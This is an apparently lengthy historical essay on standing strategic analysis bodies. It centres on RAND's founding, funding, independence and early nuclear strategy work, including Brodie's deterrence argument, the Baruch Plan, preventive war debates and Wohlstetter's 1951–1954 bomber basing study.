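# Strategic analysis bodies for new technology, from RAND's nuclear work to AI

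## What standing strategic analysis bodies do, and the problem nuclear weapons set them

A strategic analysis body is a standing institution that studies how a technology changes what rival actors can and should do. A government department, foundation or company pays for the work, and the staff study the subject for years and advise the people who make the decisions. The best-known example is the RAND Corporation, which began just after the Second World War as a research project for the US Army Air Forces, and whose analysts did much to shape American nuclear strategy up to the 1960s. Later bodies of this kind have worked for the Pentagon, for Congress and inside universities, and a detailed proposal of March 2026 would create one for artificial intelligence.

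Strategic analysis bodies differ from regulators, which make binding rules and enforce them. In 1946 American officials proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would have gone further than a regulator by holding a worldwide monopoly in most of the major areas of atomic energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Strategic analysts have no such powers, and officials can ignore them even when they call a policy foolish.

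A testing laboratory measures what a device does. The United States planned to expose about ninety-seven naval vessels to atomic blasts in the summer of 1946. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the political scientist Brodie (1946) thought such tests useful but warned that they could not settle whether sea power had a future. Even if every ship survived, a nation that had lost its cities and factories would have little use for a fleet.

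A one-off commission may ask strategic questions, but it stops work once it has reported, so no staff remain to check years later which of its assumptions failed. A five-member board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced the plan for the Atomic Development Authority in under ten weeks. The foreword to the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) repeats the board's description of its work as "a place to begin".

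A strategic analysis body is harder to distinguish from a panel that only summarises existing research, since both read a great deal of other people's work. The early CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was close to such a panel, as its main job was to collate and weigh what other agencies sent it. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with atomic energy, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

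### One bomb, one city, and no record to learn from

In February 1946 a group at Yale circulated a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the first book-length treatment of the bomb's political consequences. The book started from the proposition that one to ten bombs of the existing type could destroy any city in the world. The Hiroshima bomb had flattened about four square miles and damaged about twenty-seven. New York covers 365 square miles, but Brodie estimated that ten well-placed bombs of the Nagasaki type would stop it functioning as a city, since not every block would need to be destroyed.

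Some Air Forces officers played down the atomic bomb by arguing that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. They were partly right, because a bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its energy. A single bomb with the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT therefore wrecks much less ground than the same tonnage spread over many small bombs (about a twenty-seventh as much as 20,000 one-ton bombs, if the rule holds exactly). Brodie replied that ordinary bombing of that kind took at least 500 sorties, and that the same 500 bombers carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time.

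Defence also looked hopeless, because a city could be destroyed even if almost every atomic weapon aimed at it was shot down. On 28 August 1944, the best day of Britain's defence against the V-1 flying bomb, 101 of them approached England and the defenders shot down 97, or 96 per cent. London could withstand the other four, but they would have destroyed the city if they had carried atomic warheads.

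Militaries usually fill gaps in their knowledge by studying past operations, and wartime scientists had become very good at this. British aircrews, for example, had set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine that spotted an aircraft could on average dive that far before the attack. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, scientists found from combat records that the crews lost sight of any submarine that had dived so deep, and could hit only those that dived late and were still at about 25 feet. The crews changed the setting, and captured German sailors thought the British had a new explosive.

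There were no such records for nuclear war. Two bombs had fallen on a country that was already beaten and could not respond in kind. Herman Kahn, one of the best-known civilian nuclear strategists, argued in 1965 that nuclear war was too far from experience for historical analogy to be much help, so doctrine had to rest on abstract reasoning. Wilson's *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* quotes him as an example of how theoretical the field was from the start. The lack of experience helped the civilians. If nobody has fought a nuclear war, "we are all arm-chair generals", as Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) put it, and a general's experience gives him less of an advantage than usual over an economist.

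Strategists also had limited time before other countries built the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that the Anglo-American lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Brodie expected other powers to learn how to make the bomb in five to ten years. In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its analysts later narrowed this to mid-1953 as the most probable date, which made the forecast more precise but less accurate. They repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

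### Brodie's argument for averting war

Many of the scientists who built the bomb believed that it favoured the attacker. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led its design, called atomic weapons instruments "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had not stated. If the victim can hit back, the attacker gains very little by destroying the victim's cities a few hours before losing its own, and even a guaranteed victory would do the attacker more harm than good.

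This is *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Brodie saw that the threat need not be certain. Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 10 and its own cities at 1,000. If an attack brings retaliation with probability *p*, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, which exceeds the gain as soon as *p* passes 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that rulers weigh expected gains against losses. Brodie admitted that desperate men might again come to power, but hoped that at least their generals could see that aggression would bring serious losses.

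From this Brodie concluded, in the sentence later strategists quoted most, that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The United States was unlikely to strike first because of its political system, so it would probably receive the first blow. It therefore had to build forces that could survive an attack far worse than Pearl Harbor. Brodie wanted the retaliatory force scattered over many remote reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications and a commander free to act if Washington were destroyed.

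Strategists later called the attack that opens a nuclear war a *first strike*, and the reply with whatever survives it a *second strike*. Bombers parked in the open on a few airfields may be worthless for a second strike, though they are useful for a first. A missile submarine hidden at sea is the standard example of a second-strike weapon. A participant in later American weapons decisions told American Heritage that planners preferred the Polaris submarine for its value as a second-strike weapon, and liked missiles in dispersed concrete silos because the Soviets would have had to use several missiles to destroy one of them.

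Brodie's case had weaknesses, several of which he pointed out himself. Fear of nuclear war might deter attacks on great powers but encourage blackmail of other countries, much as Hitler had won territory without fighting because his opponents dreaded war. If war did break out, each side would worry that it might lose the chance to use its bombs if it waited. He was less cautious in his belief that an attacker could always be identified. That belief rested partly on there being only two or three great powers, and it fits bomber raids better than attacks with some other weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that some of his predictions were wrong but ranks nobody above him for foresight about the nuclear future.

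### The Baruch Plan

The obvious alternative was to get rid of the bombs. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his plan, which was mostly the Lilienthal board's, an international authority would own or control the materials and plants needed to make weapons. Baruch added enforcement, which the board had left out so as not to signal distrust of Moscow. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it.

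Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and compliance checks afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

The Department of Energy history gives some reason to doubt that a softer American offer would have worked. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the Soviet bomb project was already under way. But the history is the US government's account of its own proposal, and it also records that Washington never considered concessions on the overall plan.

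Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute, had already identified a difficulty that skilled negotiation could not remove. In his introduction to the book by Brodie and colleagues, he observed that the temptation to cheat grows as disarmament succeeds. Ten hidden bombs make no difference when two rivals hold a thousand each, but they give one side a monopoly when both are supposed to have none. Dunn concluded that a treaty would need both inspection and some power of retaliation behind it, so that a country that cheated could expect devastation. He doubted that any simple formula existed, and saw the job as the "patient examination of a whole mosaic of related problems", continuing indefinitely, which is work suited to a permanent staff.

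### Preventive war

Another response was *preventive war*, using the American monopoly before it ran out. A preventive war is an attack on a rival that has not attacked, made in the expectation that it will be more dangerous later. Time's *Background For War* set out the case in 1950: American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater, and once the Soviets had a couple of hundred bombs, they could wreck American industrial centres however many bombs the United States had.

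Some of the advocates held high office. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, was the main author of an official report arguing that building a force to destroy another country is already an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) also traces the idea through official channels. The board that evaluated the 1946 ship tests reported in December 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country must be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with those paragraphs bracketed for the president's attention.

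Harry Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Anderson lost his post in 1950 after recommending such a war in an interview. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council policy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military build-up, opposed preventive war on practical and moral grounds. It argued that atomic attack alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Eurasia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that such an attack would make it hard to build a decent international order afterward.

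Historians differ on how close the idea came to policy. *Historical Trends on Preemption* holds that it never got a serious hearing, mainly because Americans were morally averse to starting wars. Gentile's bracketed paragraphs are hard to reconcile with "never", though they show only that the chiefs thought the president should consider the change. Gentile also found, probably more importantly for what followed, that American war plans between 1945 and 1950 aimed to win by destroying Soviet industry from the air, and that planners treated deterrence as an added benefit. The armed forces had not yet accepted what Brodie proposed in his famous sentence.

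### Counterforce and crisis stability

*NSC 68* rejected striking first unless a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, in which case the United States should try to strike before the attack landed. This exception was a problem because the Soviet Union could reason the same way.

Suppose two countries each keep 20 bombers on two airfields, and one atomic bomb can destroy an airfield. Whichever country attacks first needs only two bombers to eliminate the other's 20. Even if neither government wants a war, once both think war is likely, each has a strong reason to attack first and knows that the other does too. If each country instead spreads its bombers over 20 airfields, an attacker must send all 20 of its own. If nine in ten succeed, two enemy bombers survive to destroy two cities, while the attacker has none left to send. This removes most of the reason to attack first. Strategists call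 this second situation *crisis stability*, meaning that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it expects war.

*Counterforce* means aiming at the other side's airfields rather than its cities, such as an American bomb meant for a Soviet bomber base instead of the middle of Leningrad. It may spare civilians, and a bomber destroyed on the ground cannot reach home territory. But it also gives the other side a reason to launch early. Strategists disagreed for decades about how much weight to give each of these considerations, and Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling became known for their work on the question.

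### Six questions for comparing the cases

Good reasoning about such problems did not guarantee that anyone would use it. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* traces both RAND's best years and its relative decline largely to money, staff and clients. It is therefore worth asking of any strategic analysis body who paid for it, who worked there, what information it had access to, who listened to it, what it changed, and how it ended or survived.

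The CIA office that missed the Soviet bomb shows why the answers matter, though it was not a strategic analysis body. The government funded it, and its atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, many from the wartime bomb project. Steury suggests that people used to hard data may have undervalued reports from spies. In one such report, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, revealed that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts set this aside because pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviets lacked the ore.

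The office had cut itself off from nearly the whole defence and foreign policy establishment. Yet it was right on the larger question of whether the Soviet Union would attack the West. It held throughout that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack, and a CIA historian credits it with calming Western governments. The office still closed in late 1950, and its critics cited the missed bomb first among its failures.

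## How RAND was set up, paid for and staffed, 1945–1960

RAND grew out of the US Army Air Forces' experience with civilian scientists during the war. The scientists studied combat records, a method that had corrected the British depth charges and became known as *operations research*. In the Pacific, American analysts recommended removing the armour from B-29 bombers to make them faster. Under Air Forces doctrine, unprotected bombers were considered easy targets, but Prasad and Schneider report that more of them came home because Japanese defences could not keep up.

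General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Air Forces, expected to lose these people when peace came. Civil service pay was too low to hold them, and a university could not easily do classified work. He also had doubts about industry, since a manufacturer that advised the Air Forces on future weapons would have a conflict of interest. He still chose a manufacturer, the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its president, Donald Douglas, was an old hunting and fishing friend whose daughter had married Arnold's son. On 30 September 1945 Frank Collbohm, an engineer at the company, brought Arnold an offer from Douglas to house an independent group of civilians. At lunch the next day, according to American Heritage, Arnold pledged $10 million of the $30 million left in his wartime research budget. That was enough to run the group for a few years without pressure to show early results.

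Project RAND (for "research and development") became a separate division of Douglas in Santa Monica, California, in March 1946. General Curtis LeMay gave it its first task, which was to report within three weeks on whether a satellite was feasible. LeMay knew the Navy had commissioned two companies to report on the same subject. RAND delivered its study in May, two days before the Navy's, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of anniversary essays. By the autumn of 1947 the project had 150 staff.

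The conflict of interest soon led Douglas to complain. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a biography of the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, recounts that the company's managers came to think the Air Force was giving contracts to competitors to avoid seeming to favour Douglas. RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation on 14 May 1948, on the advice of Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer who had been business manager of MIT's wartime radar laboratory. Douglas formally transferred the Air Force contract to it on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation provided an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave RAND $1 million in working capital. The foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could take up new subjects, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

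Other agencies later copied the nonprofit form for much the same reasons. Smith (1967) explains in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations* that the government had no staff of its own for tasks such as strategic planning, that civil service rules made it hard to recruit any, and that commercial firms could have conflicts of interest. A House committee report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961), called such contracts largely "a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". That description partly fits Arnold's motives in 1945.

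### What the contract allowed

RAND's terms of reference, which LeMay's office wrote in 1946, called for "scientific study and research on the broad subject of air warfare" to recommend "preferred" methods and equipment. In a briefing from about 1955, RAND said that it and the Air Force used "preferred" in the economist's sense, meaning whatever does a given job at the lowest cost or does the most for a given sum. The Air Force regulation on RAND also mentioned "alternative strategies", so analysts could look well beyond the choice of aircraft. The agreement let RAND start its own research and turn down Air Force requests that did not suit its staff, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*.

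Both sides used these freedoms with some tact. In about 1954 the Air Force asked its main staff agencies to list long-range problems for RAND, and RAND was already studying or had scheduled most of the problems they listed. The briefing presented this overlap as a sign of good mutual understanding. The overlap also suggests that RAND, when left to choose, mostly chose what its sponsor would have asked for. When the Air Force requested work on logistics, RAND replied that it knew almost nothing about the subject and recommended another organisation. The Air Force persisted, and RAND set up a logistics programme.

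In the mid-1950s RAND's seven divisions covered aircraft, economics, electronics, mathematics, missiles, nuclear physics and social science. Division heads hired whom they liked within their budgets, and the leader of a large study borrowed people from several divisions. RAND mixed them because a question such as which bomber force to buy depends on engineering, supply, politics and the enemy's behaviour, and nobody is an expert in more than one or two of these.

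RAND called its way of combining such judgments *systems analysis*, a term coined by Ed Paxson of the mathematics division. Analysts compared the cost and effect of whole alternative ways of reaching a goal, under stated assumptions about an opponent, and could question the goal itself. An operations researcher asks how best to use the bombers a country has, while a systems analyst asks what sort of bomber the mission needs. Paxson's first study, begun in 1947, compared some 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs for a campaign against the Soviet Union. It took several years and was of little use to war planners, but the Air Force kept paying RAND.

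Before RAND released a study, colleagues criticized it harshly in sessions known as "murder boards". Most of RAND's writing was informal. It issued more than 180 research memoranda in one year of the mid-1950s but only ten to fifteen major technical reports. A RAND briefing described personal contact as perhaps the quickest and most effective way of reaching the Air Force.

Security rules made this mixing harder. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear information, refused RAND's staff the necessary clearances until July 1947, when it gave in to pressure from LeMay. The physicists then worked behind an electronic door, on poor terms with many of their colleagues. New arrivals also had to wait for clearance. Phyllis Greifinger, a physicist who joined in 1955, waited in a rented office, according to *Early RAND*, a collection of staff memories (Digby 2001).

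Santa Monica was a seven-to-ten-hour flight from Washington, and the distance probably spared RAND's analysts many small requests. To avoid becoming remote, RAND kept an associate director in Washington, received about 35 visitors a day in California and took in promising Air Force officers as residents. Frank Stanton, a member of RAND's board, said in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that without relationships at the top of the Air Force, there was no way to get RAND's output considered, let alone carried out.

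### From mathematicians to social scientists

RAND's first staff were engineers and mathematicians. John Williams, its fifth employee and head of mathematics, was fascinated by *game theory*, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann, who had founded the subject with a paper in 1928, became a part-time consultant in December 1947 for $200 a month.

A small example shows what the theory offered a military planner. An attacker can send one bomber against either of two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the defender, who has enough guns to protect only one. If the defender always guards the more valuable target, the attacker can destroy the other every time. The defender does better by choosing at random, with a three-in-four chance of guarding the more valuable target. The attacker can then expect 3 × ¼ = ¾ from attacking that target and 1 × ¾ = ¾ from attacking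 the other, so neither is a better choice. By the same reasoning, the attacker should also choose at random, with a three-in-four chance of attacking the less valuable target.

All of this depends on the 3 and the 1, and mathematicians had no special knowledge of what governments value. Williams therefore took up his colleague Olaf Helmer's suggestion that RAND hire economists and social scientists. Collbohm and many of the engineers doubted that such people would be useful, but Williams persuaded Collbohm, and LeMay approved. In September 1947 Williams held a conference in New York to look for recruits. The guests included Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologist Hans Speier, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and a screenwriter. In 1948 Hitch took charge of economics in Santa Monica and Speier took charge of social science in Washington. Brodie joined RAND in 1951.

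Engineers dominated RAND's early studies and tended to regard budgets as arbitrary obstacles put up by officials. Marshall and the other economists changed the engineers' view by arguing that a budget reflects real scarcity, so a bomber has to be judged against whatever else the same money would buy.

RAND paid well for such people. Marshall, who arrived from the University of Chicago in January 1949, got 50 per cent more than his next-best offer. Staff flew first class, and a summer programme brought in outside academics to work on hard problems. Managers often relied on researchers to recommend clever friends and former colleagues. The average age in 1950 was under 30.

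Much of these people's work had little to do with nuclear strategy. RAND analysts were the first to recommend satellites for observing the weather, and a 1954 report was the basis for the first American military satellite programme. Others developed *linear programming*, a method of finding the cheapest or most productive mix of activities when costs and resource use rise in proportion to quantity. Marshall and the physicist Herman Kahn worked on *Monte Carlo* methods, which estimate the outcome of a complicated process by simulating it many times with random inputs. The staff built one of the first modern computers, which was running by 1953, and in 1955 published a book of a million random digits. Six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on artificial intelligence, published in 1963, had already come out as RAND reports, according to RAND's *Our History*.

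Some accounts overstate what this work achieved. Prasad and Schneider credit RAND scholars with developing the basics of game theory, but von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published their book on it in 1944, before RAND existed. Invention & Technology says the 1946 satellite study prepared the United States to respond quickly to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. But the RAND analyst Carl Builder wrote in the anniversary volume that the study attracted little attention at first, and that RAND may have foreseen the future of space operations without shaping it.

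### Why RAND was so productive

*The Flaring of Intellectual Outliers* (Augier, March and Marshall, 2015) attributes RAND's best years to the way it was organised. The staff believed that fundamental research would yield practical ideas, and they worked with optimism and urgency. Managers hired through friendships, welcomed ambitious renegades and gave people from different fields many chances to meet. Williams planned the 1953 headquarters around a grid of courtyards so that economists would keep running into physicists. Digby, who worked at RAND in this period, likewise credits managers who put up with "some pretty strange idiosyncrasies" to get bright and dedicated people. Marshall was writing about his own youth and friends, so he may well have overrated RAND's atmosphere.

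In Builder's account, however, anyone at RAND with a radical idea first had to get past specialists whose knowledge it threatened, and then managers nervous about clients. He attributed RAND's reputation for innovation more to the stubbornness of certain individuals than to the research environment.

That would make talent the main cause, and the war had helped bring that talent together. Williams and Helmer had worked together on a wartime mathematics panel, and Hitch had assessed bomb damage from England. But the supply of experienced war scientists explains RAND's senior staff better than its junior staff. Marshall had spent the war working in a factory and Kahn as a telephone linesman in Asia, and both came to RAND straight from graduate school. Talent is also hard to separate from money, since RAND outbid universities for the people it wanted.

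Unconditional money was not enough to keep RAND creative, though Arnold's $10 million clearly gave it time for failures like Paxson's. Between 1948 and 1962 RAND grew from 225 employees and a $3.5 million budget to 1,100 employees and more than $20 million, according to Lee (2015), who summarised the work of Augier and colleagues for Stanford's business school. Spending per employee rose from about $15,600 to at least $18,000, before adjusting for inflation. Yet Augier and colleagues believe the creative burst lasted only about a decade from the late 1940s, fading while the budget was still growing. They blame overconfidence, committees and a staff too large for everyone to know each other. Prasad and Schneider put the end around 1960 and blame RAND's new clients, each with its own requirements. RAND was getting bigger and adding clients in the same years, so it is unclear from the timing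 of the decline which mattered more.

RAND's split between Washington and California is somewhat better evidence that daily contact mattered. The social scientists in Washington had the same sponsor as their colleagues in California and faced the same Soviet threat, but they could not take part in many of the major studies. Schutte reports that they never became a coherent part of the organisation and that the separation caused lasting distrust. Marshall spent most of 1949 isolated among them and flourished after he moved to Santa Monica in 1950. The evidence is still weak, because many engineers looked down on social science and might have ignored it even if they had worked alongside the social scientists.

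The urgency of the Cold War can explain why people worked late but not why RAND stood out, because by 1961 the United States had more than 350 new nonprofit research organisations, most of them working on missiles, electronics or atomic technology under the same threat. A fairer test would compare RAND with the projects that received Arnold's other two $10 million packages, which he also meant for the study of intercontinental warfare. Historians could also compare what researchers published before, during and after their time at RAND. If they did equally good work elsewhere, the organisation deserves less of the credit.

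### How independent RAND was

According to Prasad and Schneider, the Air Force provided 95 per cent of RAND's outside funding at the start and still 68 per cent in 1959. They also report that in the 1950s Air Force contracts made up 56 per cent of RAND's work and other sponsors' contracts 7 per cent, and that RAND used contract profits to pay for the remaining 37 per cent, which was research of its own choosing. Profits could hardly have covered all of that research, because they would have had to equal nearly 60 per cent of the cost of the sponsored work, which is implausible for a government contract. More likely, RAND proposed much of it under the Air Force contract itself. In that case, RAND's freedom depended on the Air Force's continued willingness to pay for subjects it had not picked.

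Collbohm, who ran RAND until 1967, protected this arrangement by insisting that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study or conclude and, at least in the 1950s, that RAND should have only one real client. Ed Barlow, who joined in 1948, recalled in Digby's collection that Collbohm did not want to work for the Army or the Navy, and doubted that the Department of Defense would last, because its civilians came and went. Having a single client limited what staff could work on. When Barlow told Collbohm in 1960 that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something more constructive, Collbohm said he was free to do so, but that there would be no money to pay him.

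To keep the client's trust, the staff also had to limit what they said in public. Barlow remembered an understanding that they would not discuss findings outside Air Force circles. But RAND's briefing describes an approved list of other recipients that included the Army and Navy, so the understanding probably applied more to conversation and unfinished work than to completed reports. Either way, an analyst who thought the Air Force was wrong could not easily appeal to newspapers or Congress.

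It is less clear that the Air Force suppressed particular ideas. Kahn argued that fallout shelters and other civil defence would strengthen deterrence at a reasonable cost. He felt that Collbohm was squelching him, and left to found the Hudson Institute. Some senior Air Force officers did find Kahn's style of advocacy repugnant. But according to Digby, much of Collbohm's hostility came from his experience during the war, when other engineers made fun of him for disguising Douglas factories by having city streets painted on their roofs.

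Several former colleagues remembered Collbohm defending RAND against its sponsor. George Tanham, later a vice president, described a dinner during a dispute over restrictions that the Secretary of the Air Force wanted to impose. After several martinis, Collbohm said he would close RAND if the secretary did not give in the next day. Collbohm returned from the meeting the next morning and said the secretary had agreed. Tanham told this story years later in a tribute to Collbohm, so it may be embellished.

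After RAND analysts briefed a Pentagon committee on intercontinental missiles in late 1953, officials asked whether RAND would take over the engineering direction of the whole project. Some of the staff wanted Collbohm to consider it, but he declined at once because he thought it would change RAND too much. The job went to a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, whose largest shareholder was a manufacturer. Other contractors disliked giving their technical data to a likely competitor, and in 1959 a House committee concluded that the part of the business directing the missile work would have to become a nonprofit to have a future with the Air Force. As a nonprofit, RAND would have avoided the complaint about profits, but it would still have been in the awkward position of supervising the firms whose weapons it compared.

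RAND also delivered conclusions that the Air Force, its sponsor, did not want. The Air Force commissioned a study of the Navy's Polaris missile submarines to show that they were inferior to bombers, but RAND found them superior. In 1959 another study questioned the value of the B-70, a planned Air Force bomber. The Air Force froze RAND's budget the same year. Prasad and Schneider presume that these disputes were part of the reason, but the Air Force's own budget had been shrinking since 1955, which may explain the freeze instead. Air Force funding did not stop analysts from replacing the sponsor's question with a different one, as Albert Wohlstetter's team did when asked where to put new bomber bases.

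## RAND's study of where to base bombers, 1951–1954

Wohlstetter's basing study followed a much larger RAND study, Paxson's comparison of bombers and bombs. Paxson's team set the amount of damage an atomic campaign had to do, then looked for the cheapest way to do it. By 1950 Paxson had settled on a large fleet of inexpensive turboprop bombers that would overwhelm Soviet defences by numbers. Air Force leaders wanted fast jets and rejected the study. Many had flown bombers themselves, and they disliked a calculation that counted the price of lost aircraft but gave little weight to the lives of the crews.

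Paxson's answer depended a good deal on his choice to minimise cost. As Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues later explained in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), extra range makes any bomber larger and more expensive, and the cost rises faster for jets than for turboprops. Anyone looking for the cheapest way to bomb distant targets is therefore likely to choose turboprops, regardless of pilots' preferences. Wohlstetter's team took no side in that dispute. The team took as given the bombers the Air Force already planned to buy, and warned readers more than once that its results were about choosing bases and should not be used to choose between bombers.

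### How the question changed

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. Its main bomber for the next few years was the B-47, a jet that could carry an atomic bomb 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling. Along the routes the bombers would fly, even the closest bases in the United States were 3,300 to 6,700 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956, including reconnaissance versions, and to keep most of them on some 30 bases at home in peacetime. Once war began, nearly all the combat-ready bombers would move to bases in Britain, French Morocco and elsewhere, and fight from there.

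According to RAND's anniversary volume, Air Force planners expected RAND to recommend the bases and bomber assignments that would make the force as effective as possible. They assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first, so they worried less about whether the bases could survive an attack.

Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, worked on the problem with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. They compared whole systems of bases to find which would let bombers destroy most of a fixed list of Soviet targets at the lowest cost in the first two months of a war, while the bases were under attack by Soviet bombers. The main list had 100 aiming points in industries such as steel, petroleum and aircraft engines. Brodie had argued in 1946 that a retaliatory force must be able to survive a first blow. Wohlstetter's team tried to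 work out what survival would cost and which ways of achieving it were worth the money.

Moving the bombers closer to the Soviet Union shortened their flight to the targets but also the Soviet flight to their bases, a drawback the original question left out. The team thought that keeping the whole force forward and ready to attack might invite a Soviet strike, much as the fleet at Pearl Harbor had invited a Japanese one.

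The analysts therefore measured four distances for every base: to the targets, to favourable points for entering Soviet air defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack. Bases near the Soviet Union did better on the first two, and bases in the United States did better on the other two. The team's main work was converting all four into dollars and lost bombers so that it could add them up.

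### What the team needed to know

Much of the information used in the study was secret. The team used the Air Force's plans for building bases and moving bombers overseas, its procedures for evacuating airfields, and its figures for aircraft performance and operating costs. A Top Secret intelligence estimate of October 1952 gave the likely size of the Soviet bomb stockpile, and a Secret manual from the armed services gave the size of the craters that atomic bombs would make. According to American Heritage, an analyst in those years needed a special atomic clearance even to hear the phrase "intercontinental ballistic missile".

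RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) gave colleagues a list of existing and planned overseas bases. It warned them that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, did not necessarily plan to use those bases, and that neither list was likely to be the best.

The team's report used illustrative patterns of attack and did not refer to any of Strategic Air Command's actual war plans, past or current. This probably made the report easier to circulate, but readers outside the command could not tell how closely the simulated campaigns matched the war that the command intended to fight.

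Information about the Soviet side was much worse. American knowledge of Soviet bomber bases came partly from German photographs taken during the Second World War. The intelligence estimate was that the Soviet stockpile would reach the equivalent of about 400 bombs of 100 kilotons each by 1956, but the true figure might be anywhere from 200 to 800. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The team therefore ran its campaigns against several sizes of Soviet attack and looked for a system that did well against all of them.

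### Four ways to base the bombers

The team compared four broad systems. Under *forward basing*, which was close to the Air Force's plan, bombers would move overseas at the start of a war and return to bases there between raids. *Intermediate basing* kept them outside the United States but farther from Soviet airfields, for example in Labrador and Newfoundland. In the other two systems, the bombers were based in the United States. With *air refuelling*, tankers refuelled them in flight. With *ground refuelling*, they landed briefly overseas on the way to the target, on the way back or both.

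The main argument for forward basing was speed. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a case in which a force based overseas could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home, so it could match the home force with less than 40 per cent of the bombers. They noted that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight.

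The 1954 report accepted that bombers could fly more often if their flights were shorter. In one comparison, it assumed that each bomber based overseas flew twice as often as each bomber based at home, and found that a force using ground refuelling would still destroy targets faster for the same money. Forward basing used too much of the budget on defences, supplies and bombers that never left the ground. The report also questioned how much speed mattered in attacks on industry. Destroying a steel mill a month earlier would make little difference at the front, because turning steel into finished weapons takes many months. Speed mattered much more in attacks on Soviet bomber bases and advancing armies.

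Air refuelling avoided the danger overseas but was extremely expensive. Longer range required more tankers, some of which needed refuelling themselves. A B-47 force supported by tankers cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefuelled radius of 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200. An overseas refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the base's defences.

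Ground refuelling was the cheapest option even before the team considered attacks on the bases. A B-47 campaign against the main target list would have cost $15.4 billion over three years with ground refuelling, $19.9 billion with forward basing and $39.6 billion with air refuelling. These totals included the cost of bombers lost to Soviet fighters, but not of those destroyed on the ground.

### What a Soviet attack would do

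About two-thirds of the overseas bases were within reach of Soviet light jet bombers, and every overseas base meant for regular operations was within reach of the larger Tu-4. Radar could not give much warning because most of the bases were within 100 miles of the sea. The Air Force could not rely on secrecy either, because Soviet observers could watch its peacetime exercises and its plan for moving bombers overseas was not highly classified.

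Under the Air Force's plan, B-47s might spend as long as three days on overseas bases before their first strike, leaving them exposed to Soviet attack. Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would need 4.5 to 8.5 hours to detect bombers in Britain, pass on the news, prepare an attack and fly it. For French Morocco, the estimate was 10.5 to 17.5 hours. A wing of B-47s that stopped only to refuel could leave within two hours, before an attack was expected to arrive.

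Bombers in the United States were safer only if they had enough warning to take off. Eighteen of the 30 home bases would get less than two hours' warning, and some less than one. The team expected a surprise attack with 120 Soviet bombs on these bases to destroy or seriously damage 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, that share would fall below 20 per cent.

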